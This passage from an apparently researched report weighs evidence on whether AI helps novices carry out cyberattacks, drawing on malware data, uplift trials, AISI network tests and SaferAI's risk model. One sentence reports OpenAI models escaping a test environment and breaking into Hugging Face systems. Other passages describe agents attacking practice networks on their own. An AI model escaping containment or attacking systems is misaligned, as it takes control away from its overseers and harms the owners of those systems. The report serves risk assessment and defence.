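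Many of the other 393 were not intended for use against victims. Some were researchers' demonstrations, a few of which demanded ransom at a Bitcoin address from which nobody could collect the money. Others came from companies testing their own defences. The 393 also included ordinary malware that used the name of a popular AI product to attract downloads.

Unit 42 concludes that making malware and getting it to work against a defended target are different problems, and that AI has so far helped only with the first. That fits what Talos found in the logs. But "AI-linked" is a very loose label, even for the 12 samples that reached customers:

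| What reached customers' machines | Samples | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a language model wrote part of it |
| Fake recipe-finding app | 1 | Presented to victims as an AI application |
| Fake Dropbox installer that gives attackers hidden access | 1 | Unit 42 associates the installer with AI-written code |
| Program that steals information | 1 | Arrived through an attack that used AI at an earlier step |
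| Fake part of a security product | 1 | Spread alongside AI-themed bait |

(The text of the analysis mentions seven FunkSec samples, but its list contains eight, and only eight makes the total come to 12.)

Three of the five types are linked to AI in some way other than AI having written the malware that ended up on the victim's machine. The fake recipe app was by far the most widespread, appearing at more than 50 organisations, though the company says its products blocked it at all of them. Its spread is better evidence of people's interest in AI apps than of anyone's ability to program with AI.

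FunkSec is the best candidate for malware that a less skilled developer might have made. Unit 42 points out that its makers produced seven builds between 1 and 6 January 2025 and thinks this pace suggests AI assistance. The pace alone is weak evidence, because a competent programmer can change a few lines and rebuild a program several times a day. It also doesn't show how much the developer knew.

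A more serious limitation is that the analysis, published on 25 August 2026, uses records from customers' machines that cover only December 2024 to June 2025. The records end before the mass adoption of AI coding in the underground in January 2026, so they can't show whether it changed anything. If any of the 405 samples were created after June 2025, they couldn't have appeared in the records, and the 3 per cent figure would be too low.

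The figure also lacks a comparison with ordinary malware. Public collections contain plenty of ordinary malware that never reaches a given company's customers. If only 3 per cent of it does, then AI-linked malware reaches those customers just as often.

One company's customers aren't typical victims, either, because they are organisations that pay for protection. A novice's malware would have a better chance against a small shop or a home computer with out-of-date software. The 405 samples also include only malware with a visible connection to AI. A program that a novice made with a chatbot would count as ordinary malware if it showed no trace of how it was made.

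### Attacks that agents helped to run

The 2026 incidents are different because AI seems to have helped carry out the attacks themselves. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November) describes an attack investigated by the security company Bitdefender. The attacker broke into a group of UK schools and moved from one school's network to others. Bitdefender concluded that a person did some of the work and an AI agent probably did the rest.

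Much of the evidence that an agent was involved comes from timing. Each of nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after a failure, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten everything. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite. Starting a new task took minutes, which suggested that a person was reading the results and deciding what to do next. The attacker also made mistakes typical of a language model relying on memory instead of a manual.

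Baciu cautions that investigators couldn't examine the attacker's computer, so they don't know which model was involved and can't rule out that a person was copying messages between a chatbot and the victim's network. News coverage was less cautious. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) ran under a summary that called the attacks "AI-automated".

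The attacker was an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM, someone who carries out attacks with ransomware the group supplies. The affiliate didn't need to write malware, and nothing else in the toolkit was new. Bitdefender had earlier analysed about 700,000 security incidents and found that 84 per cent of the serious attacks misused legitimate tools already on victims' computers. So for much of this kind of crime, the important skill is knowing what to do inside somebody else's network.

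AI may have supplied some of that skill here. In Baciu's interpretation, the attacker gave the model repetitive work in which problems are fixed by reading the error and trying again. This could describe an experienced intruder saving time or a weaker one who would have given up at the first error without help. Both would look much the same on the schools' network, so the attack is better evidence that agents are useful to criminals than that they are useful to novices.

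In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported ransomware run by an AI agent. The more of an attack an agent carries out, the less can be inferred from the attack about its operator. Somebody still has to choose a target, set up the agent and collect the money, but that person may not be a competent programmer, even if the attack is competent.

Other Bitdefender research found APT36, an established cyber-espionage group, using models to produce malware in bulk, so heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily mean a novice is involved. According to Hughes and colleagues, the eye-catching examples of AI-assisted hacking have almost always involved states or state-linked groups.

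Biasini points to an incident in which OpenAI's models, during an authorised test with relaxed safeguards, escaped from their test environment and broke into working systems at Hugging Face. They found and combined real security flaws without human direction. The incident makes it hard to argue that models lack the ability to carry out such attacks, but it does not show whether a novice could obtain such a model and direct it at a target of their choice.

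### What "linked to AI" means in the 84 per cent claim

An October 2026 CBS News headline, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, seemed to suggest that most ransomware attacks already depended on AI. If they did, the low numbers from forums and customer machines would look badly out of date. The 84% figure comes from a survey by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems organisations use to manage logins.

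*Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. According to the article, 84 per cent of the surveyed victims had experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI. Because this figure comes from a survey of victims and not an examination of attacks, it doesn't show what share of attacks involved AI.

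A share of victims can be much higher than a share of attacks. Pogorelec reports that 69 per cent of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year. Imagine that AI plays a part in 40 per cent of attacks, independently each time, and that an organisation suffers three. The chance that at least one of them involves AI is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

If the survey counted a victim whenever at least one attack against it involved AI, the figure could be near 84 per cent even if most attacks did not involve AI.

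A bigger problem is that "exploited AI" may include attacks on the victim's own AI systems, which attackers can carry out without using AI themselves. CBS News also reports that 44 per cent of victims said their own AI systems had been exploited. If the 84 per cent includes all of these victims, only 40 per cent reported some other use of AI and no attack on their own AI systems.

Even the remaining cases may have little to do with making malware. Proofpoint (2026), another security company, found that 65 per cent of organisations affected by ransomware said AI had made the attacks more effective, which it attributes to more convincing phishing, impersonation and theft of login details. If a criminal polishes an email with a chatbot and then uses rented ransomware, the attack is linked to AI, but AI has not changed how much programming skill it required.

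It is also unclear how most victims would know whether AI was used. Bitdefender's specialists had to study the gaps between commands to conclude that an agent had probably taken part in the attack on the schools, and they still couldn't confirm it. An IT manager recovering from an attack will often have much less evidence. Companies that sell protection also have an interest in alarming results, although this doesn't make the answers false.

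The survey is reasonable evidence that many victims believe AI played some part in the attacks on them. It can't be used to estimate how many attackers were novices, or how many attacks wouldn't have happened without AI.

### What field evidence can show about novices

The Talos logs show that AI can help an unskilled person make working malware, and the ransomware seller Anthropic described is a plausible example of someone who went further and tried to sell the result. The field evidence also counts against a sudden, large increase in effective malware from beginners, at least on open forums up to July 2026, because a change that large should have left clearer signs.

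A smaller change could easily go unnoticed. Suppose 1,000 novices try to make malware with AI, 50 get something to run, and five harm a victim (all invented numbers). A forum researcher might see a few dozen complaints, a security company might find two or three of the programs, and an AI company would see only the people who used its own models. None of them would know how many people had tried, or how many would have harmed a victim without AI. If only one would have, AI has multiplied the number of successful novices by five, and the available data would look almost exactly as they do now.

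Novices who succeed in building malware matter most, but they are the hardest to identify because they have reasons to keep quiet. Those who fail tend to ask for help in public. Investigators could once treat clumsy code as a sign of an inexperienced author, but a novice with a good model can now produce tidy code. As models improve, it will become harder to tell from a piece of malware how much its maker knew.

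Better evidence would have to come from studying people instead of programs. When police seize a suspect's computer, they may find both the prompt logs and whatever the suspect wrote before using AI. Comparing the two would show what the suspect gained from AI, which can't be determined from the Talos logs or the forum threads. Even a few dozen such cases would help, though they would include only people who got caught. Controlled trials such as RAND's avoid that problem by choosing the novices in advance.

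## What controlled trials show about novices

In a controlled trial, researchers recruit novices and randomly choose which of them get the AI. The rest show what similar people can do without it.

### How an uplift trial works

In the simplest design, a control group has the internet but no AI, and a treatment group has both. Random assignment should spread talent, patience and earlier experience about evenly between the groups. If one group then does much better, the AI is the most likely reason.

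All participants attempt the same harmless substitute for the crime, such as breaking into a practice computer. Careful researchers register their main outcome in advance so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. They also don't tell the markers which participants had AI, though the participants themselves know because there is no placebo for a chatbot.

The researchers then ask whether chance could explain the difference. They usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time when AI has no effect. AI may still help even if the result isn't significant, because the trial may have had too few people to detect the effect, or a task so hard that almost nobody finished it.

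These two problems make each other worse. If AI doubles the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent, a trial with about 42 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of getting a significant result. If the task is much harder and AI doubles the rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the trial needs about 435 people in each group for the same chance. Recent trials have had about 150 people in total.

The best-known early trials date from 2024. OpenAI and RAND each tested whether a language model helped people with biology, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that these trials covered only planning and looking things up. Meta had staff volunteers try hacking exercises with help from Llama 3. None of the three organizations reported a statistically significant advantage, but the models they tested are now several generations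 old.

### RAND's trial of AI advice

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more relevant trial, which RAND ran for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half could use leading chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants tried to complete three attack chains, each a series of steps that made up a whole attack on a practice target.

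AI generally made no significant difference to whether people completed a whole chain, whatever their skill level. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without it, which shows that a 2025 chatbot wasn't enough to get most people through a difficult attack. Because so few people succeeded in either case, the harder chains can't show much about how AI changes a novice's chances.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. It may seem odd that a gain of 18 points could be due to chance. But suppose there were 40 novices in each group, and that 30 per cent finished without AI and 48 per cent with it (only the 18-point gap is real). The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a gap, would be:

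√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39, so novices might have gained nothing or more than doubled their chances.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Aguirre and colleagues call it limited evidence that AI narrows the skill gap. If AI does narrow the gap, that conflicts with Hughes and colleagues' finding that AI coding help mostly benefited skilled forum members. But the easiest chain may not give a fair comparison. Technical participants may have needed little help with it, and the harder chains were too hard for almost everyone, so the trial may have had no task on which skilled people could easily show a large gain.

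Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think it came from some mix of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. Hughes and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the forums in 2026, where many newcomers started projects with AI and then got stuck. Someone who would have given up in the first hour now gets further with AI, but may still fail.

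Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences weren't significant either, and the people who finished with AI may not be comparable to those who finished without it. If AI helps some slower people finish, their times lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the gain. The chatbots' refusals also slowed some participants.

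### The same challenges, with an agent

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, with total model charges of less than $20. Participants in the first study had eight hours and a chatbot, and almost none completed the harder challenges.

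The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. They stepped in only when a process hung.

The two studies came out less than a month apart, on 28 May and 25 June 2026, and give very different impressions of what a novice can do. Much of the reason is that the trial's newest models dated from August 2025. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would have doubled twice between August 2025 and the publication of the trial:

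2^(9.5 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 4

By the time the trial's results came out, leading models could probably handle tasks about four times as long as the models tested could. The newest models were ahead of that trend.

The later RAND study used newer models, an agent instead of a chatbot, and researchers instead of novices, so comparing it with the earlier one can't show how much each change contributed to the difference in results. In at least one case, an agent also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

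Most importantly, no novices took part in the second study. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks, which is a reasonable inference because the prompts needed no expertise. But, as in the earlier tests of open-weight models, the people running the agent knew what success looked like. A novice might stop too early or believe an agent that wrongly reports success.

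There is little direct evidence on how much foundation models help novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one inexperienced volunteer for almost a year. The volunteer used an agent to attempt a rebuilt version of a hacking competition, and the study compared the results with those of 29 people who had entered the real one the year before. With only one volunteer, the study can't show how the average novice would do.

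RAND's challenges were also easier than attacking a whole company. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved every challenge in RAND's study, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

### What a person still has to know

In RAND's first study, a participant had to understand the chatbot's advice, carry it out, notice when it failed and describe the failure well enough to get better advice. A novice could get stuck at any of these steps. An agent does all of them itself, so measuring how much advice helps a novice is now less useful than asking which parts of the job the agent leaves to the person.

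RAND's challenges required very little of the user, who only had to install the program, pay for the model, state the goal and restart anything that hung. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people will find the installation daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help. They also think agents change the position of "script kiddies", hackers who run other people's code without understanding it. These hackers used to need a skilled programmer's script even to exploit a well-known flaw, and now an agent can write one on demand.

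If they are right, one of the sceptics' better arguments, that novices do better with ready-made tools than with AI, is weaker. An agent that writes and runs its own tools can be as convenient as ready-made ones, and the novice doesn't need a seller.

A real crime would require more of the person than RAND's challenges did. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant proves a break-in by finding a hidden piece of text. The designers have already chosen the target and made sure there is a way in, and finding the text confirms that the attack worked. A criminal has to pick somebody worth attacking, get hold of a model that will cooperate, avoid the police and turn the break-in into money.

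A novice's chance of success with an agent's help depends heavily on the tasks the agent doesn't take over. In an invented example, a crime takes five separate abilities, and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of having each one. The chance of having all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If an agent takes over three of them, the chance rises to 0.5², or 25 per cent. But if the novice has only a 10 per cent chance of having each of the other two, the agent raises the chance of success from about 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. The agent multiplies the chance by eight in both cases, but in the second case 99 novices out of 100 still fail.

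### Practice networks without defenders

RAND's targets were also passive. A real organisation may have staff who watch for intruders and software that blocks them, so a clumsy attacker can lose access after one mistake. AISI says its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and don't penalise an agent for setting off alerts. An agent can therefore try one approach after another, quickly and without tiring, until something works. This probably makes it look more dangerous than it would be against an actively defended company.

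Some organisations don't notice when attackers break in. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how teams from the American government's cybersecurity agency attacked two real organisations with their permission and got deep into both networks. One organisation's security staff detected and contained the first intrusion, but the other's noticed nothing. A practice network with nobody watching isn't that unrealistic for a target like the second one.

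Sperisen and colleagues note that tests of attackers alone leave out the help AI can give defenders. That help may not be enough at the moment. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September 2026 that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could. This was an official's judgement, not a measurement. At the time, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

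### AISI's hardest network

The strongest result so far on what models can do without human help came in December 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The paper describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

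OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's test network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of the runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its networks before.

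The model may still fail sometimes, even though it succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row in about one of every twenty sets of 12 attempts. Even so, the improvement is large. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had finished the much easier Last Ones in only 3 of AISI's 10 attempts. Earlier in the year, according to TechInformed, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI couldn't reliably carry out long attacks without people, but now it can, at least on simulated networks.

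The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had the cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version is different. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions when it released GPT-6 Astra.

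The test also didn't measure what novices can do. AISI's specialists set it up, and nobody without their skills tried to. The models needed no human help once started, so a novice's lack of expertise might not have mattered much. But a novice couldn't have obtained the version that AISI tested. For the most capable models, lack of access may now hinder an unskilled attacker more than lack of skill.

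These models still fail on some targets. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63 per cent on easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent on hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

### Work on a screen and work by hand

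Two biology trials help explain why an AI with extensive knowledge can still be of little help to novices. Hong and colleagues ran the larger one for the research non-profit Active Site between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, attempting five tasks without being taught how to do them. Three core tasks together represented the skilled work of making a virus, using safe materials.

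One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, it means nothing that the group without AI did slightly better. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent, and AI would have appeared to help. Active Site also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

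The researchers chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, and got further on average in every task. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis of all five tasks together. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial therefore couldn't rule out that AI had no effect, but its results suggest that a very large effect is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory.

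Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how someone else does it. People who used the models more did no better on the only core task where enough people succeeded to allow a comparison.

The second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. Novices answered difficult biology questions and did coding tasks, working for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

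That number is easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues also say that, after statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which is nearer to three and a half times. The two figures agree if 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the range they give for it (2.63 to 6.87) is indeed an odds-ratio interval. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Starting from 5 per cent:

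0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.219

0.219 ÷ (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18%

So novices with AI gave roughly three and a half times as many right answers, and still got more than four out of five wrong. The average also hides large differences between tests. These are some of the unadjusted scores:

| Test | Internet only | With AI | With AI ÷ internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
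| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| One coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

In the last test, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper they needed, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues think providing the paper was the reason. If so, much of AI's benefit in the other tests came from finding the right material, and someone who already had it gained little. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this test and some models refused to answer.

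The study was also less strictly controlled than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next instead of being assigned at random. This design compares each person with themselves, but two or three unusually good users of AI could have affected the result a lot. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding task.

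On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, for example, the model scored 60.5 per cent and the novices scored 42.2 per cent. The novices apparently discarded good answers or wrote poor prompts.

All three trials with human participants used roughly the same generation of models, so newer models can't explain why AI helped so much more in this study. The trials differed in how much the person had to do with the AI's answer. In Zhang and colleagues' written tests, people only had to give an answer. In RAND's trial, they had to turn advice into a long series of actions on a computer, and in Active Site's laboratory trial they had to use their hands as well. Agents can now do the computer work, which is why RAND's null result went out of date so quickly. Active Site's result is probably less out of date, since a coding agent can't do laboratory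 work for a novice.

Faking an image, cloning a voice and writing malware are all done on a computer, so the agent results are the better guide to these tasks. Finding victims and collecting their money also involve offline work, and no trial has tested how much AI helps a novice with them.

### What a better trial would measure

The most obvious gap is the lack of a trial that gives agents to many real novices. Such a trial would also need the AI-only comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, with the agent working from one fixed prompt. Novices' lack of skill would still be an obstacle if they did worse with the agent than the agent did alone, as they did with chatbots in Zhang and colleagues' study, but not if they did equally well. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) used part of this design, giving every participant in a 24-hour hacking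 competition an AI assistant, recording each exchange, and running several agents alone on the same challenges.

Researchers could also use such records to see where people make a difference, by counting how often participants got a stuck agent working again, how often they interrupted one that was doing fine, and how many believed a false report of success. These counts would show fairly directly what a person still has to know.

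As the sceptics argue, the control group should have the ready-made tools that a novice could realistically get. The tasks should be neither hopeless nor trivial. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran a pilot but still badly overestimated how many people would finish, so a larger pilot would be worth the money. Scoring each step, as they did, provides some information even when participants fail. Keeping the control group from using AI also takes effort. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the network and on participants' devices, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using it.

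The targets should include defenders. Researchers could then record how long each attacker went undetected and whether the attack succeeded. This would be expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill, so it would help to use the same team, or the same automated defences, for every group.

Researchers should also let participants quit. Volunteers in a trial are usually paid to keep trying, whereas a bored teenager can stop. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw this rise between September and November 2026 and said AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. If AI's main effect is on speed, cost and persistence, a trial with one target and a fixed time limit would miss most of it. A better trial would offer participants many practice targets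 over several weeks and count how many they tried, how many they broke into and when they quit.

None of these trials tested whether a novice can build an app and keep it running, as the maker of a nudify service must. A harmless version would be easy to design. Researchers could ask people who can't program, half of them given an AI agent, to launch an app that adds hats to photographs, serve a few hundred test customers who pay in play money, and fix whatever breaks over the next month. Researchers would learn more about how much skill builders need from the number of apps still working at the end than from another hacking challenge.

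## From better tools to more harm: attempts at an estimate

A trial can measure how often people succeed at a task. The harm to society also depends on how many people try, how often they try and how much damage each success does. SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing the risks of AI, has tried to put all of this into one model of cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected loss per year as:

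attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Most attacks take several steps, such as getting into a network and then reaching the important files. In the model, an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the chances of success for each step multiplied together.

A lower skill barrier should first increase the number of attackers, because people who couldn't have attempted a crime now can. AI may also help existing attackers complete particular steps or make more attempts. The damage from each successful attack may change less, since a ransom, for example, depends heavily on what the victim can afford.

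### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 attackers each attempt a five-step crime twice. They have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, and each completed crime does $10,000 of damage.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 × 2 × 0.5⁵ × $10,000 | $625,000 |
| AI raises two steps to 90% | 1,000 × 2 × 0.9² × 0.5³ × $10,000 | About $2.0 million |
| The number of attackers also triples | 3,000 × 2 × 0.9² × 0.5³ × $10,000 | About $6.1 million |
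| A defence then cuts one of the other steps to 5% | 3,000 × 2 × 0.9² × 0.5² × 0.05 × $10,000 | About $0.6 million |

One good defence cancels a nearly tenfold increase, even though AI still helps with two steps and there are three times as many attackers. This works only if attackers can't bypass the defended step.

The third row also assumes that the 2,000 newcomers are as good as the original attackers at the steps AI doesn't help with. If they have only a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at each of those three steps, they add about $0.5 million instead of $4 million, and the total before the new defence is about $2.5 million. So tripling the number of attackers could triple the harm or raise it by only a quarter, depending on how good the newcomers are at those three steps.

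### How SaferAI filled in the numbers

Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs who trick companies into paying altered invoices, to spies working for powerful states. They began by using mostly older data on cybercrime to build a baseline in which attackers got no real benefit from AI, and had a security expert review each scenario.

The scenario they studied most closely is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses by gangs of about ten people. The baseline is:

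10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

About four fifths of the damage per attack is the victim's cost of recovering, which the criminals never receive.

The 6.4 per cent is the product of these gangs' chances of success at several steps, each of which is already at least 50 per cent. Even if AI made every step certain, an attempt would be at most about 16 times as likely to succeed (1 ÷ 0.064), but that limit doesn't apply to growth in the number of gangs or attempts.

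To estimate what AI would change, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Nine security experts estimated each factor in the ransomware scenario for attackers with an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They answered separately, discussed their reasons and answered again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project.

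Repeating this for every scenario would have been expensive, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to see how much the total could vary.

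### More harm in seven scenarios out of nine

With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in the simplest one, phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI would help attackers write personalised emails and gather information about their targets. But the researchers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the result is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

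The model showed no consistent pattern by attacker skill, so it doesn't support the claim that AI mainly helps novices or the claim that it mainly helps experts. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios.

Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts did think that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from how the model handles uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, it uses a curve whose average is:

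(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

In an invented example, baseline damage is most likely $10 million but could be anything from $1 million to $100 million, which gives an average of $23.5 million. If a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely figure to $12 million, but gives a range of only $5 million to $25 million, the average falls to $13 million. The model then shows less harm even though the estimate has AI making a typical attack worse. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way.

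Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 per cent lower, the total would be about 37 times smaller (1 ÷ 0.3³).

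The human experts estimated a far larger increase in total losses, sometimes more than ten times as large. A few very high estimates pulled up their average, so the human figure isn't necessarily better. If it is, the results for the other eight scenarios may be much too low.

Even the simulated experts' estimates were very uncertain. Their 90 per cent range for ransomware against small businesses with late-2025 AI ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They think the model is more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. They are probably right about comparing steps within the ransomware scenario, but a ranking of all nine scenarios depends mostly on the simulated experts' estimates.

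### Benchmark scores in place of real ability

The model depends on what attackers can do with AI, which a benchmark score measures poorly. When the researchers set the level for late 2025, the best system they knew of had found five of BountyBench's 47 flaws, which were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their ranking from easiest to hardest. The model can represent ability only as finding every flaw up to a certain difficulty, so they converted this result into finding the 14 easiest. This counts 12 flaws the system had missed as found and leaves out three harder ones it had found.

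Some parts of a crime have no suitable benchmark. The researchers tied success in extorting money to Cybench, partly because it contains code-breaking puzzles, but they admit that neither of their two benchmarks fits well. Several of the human experts also struggled to infer from a hacking test whether an AI would be good at negotiating a ransom.

Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reject Cybench because models now score about 93 per cent on it. They prefer AISI's network The Last Ones, which tests a model on a whole attack but doesn't measure what a novice could do with the model.

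### How many attackers?

The baseline of ten gangs is a guess based on other guesses. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 individuals and gangs that attack with rented ransomware. They assumed that roughly a third were gangs of the right size, that 40 per cent of those attacked businesses of the right size, and so on. Their plausible range was 1 to 40 gangs. With 40 gangs instead of ten, the $102 million becomes about $410 million before accounting for any effect of AI.

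The nine experts disagreed about how many attackers AI would add. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, once the largest such operation, asked new members for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old, publicly available ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Some countered that victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a well-known group.

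This largely repeats the sceptics' argument about business obstacles, and the model can't settle it. The answer matters because, in the model, doubling the number of attackers doubles the loss if the newcomers are as capable as the existing attackers. The experts also disagreed more about quantities like this one as they considered more capable AI.

Better counts of attacks would improve the estimate, but few exist. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data for any year on the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. The number of people who tried to attack a small business and failed will be even harder to find.

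### Defenders who never respond

In SaferAI's model, attackers improve while defenders stay the same. Murray and colleagues justify this partly by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gives them some support, saying that AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers. But defenders who adopt AI more slowly still adopt it, and in the invented example a single new defence cut the loss by 90 per cent.

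A commenter, Fabien, made a broader version of this objection under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. If an attack becomes very profitable, far more people may attempt it. If losses grow, companies may spend more on defence, and governments may intervene. The model misses these reactions because it treats its factors as independent. Some would raise the total and others would lower it, so even the direction of the error is hard to know. SaferAI's team agreed that the biggest drawback of such models at present is probably that they are static.

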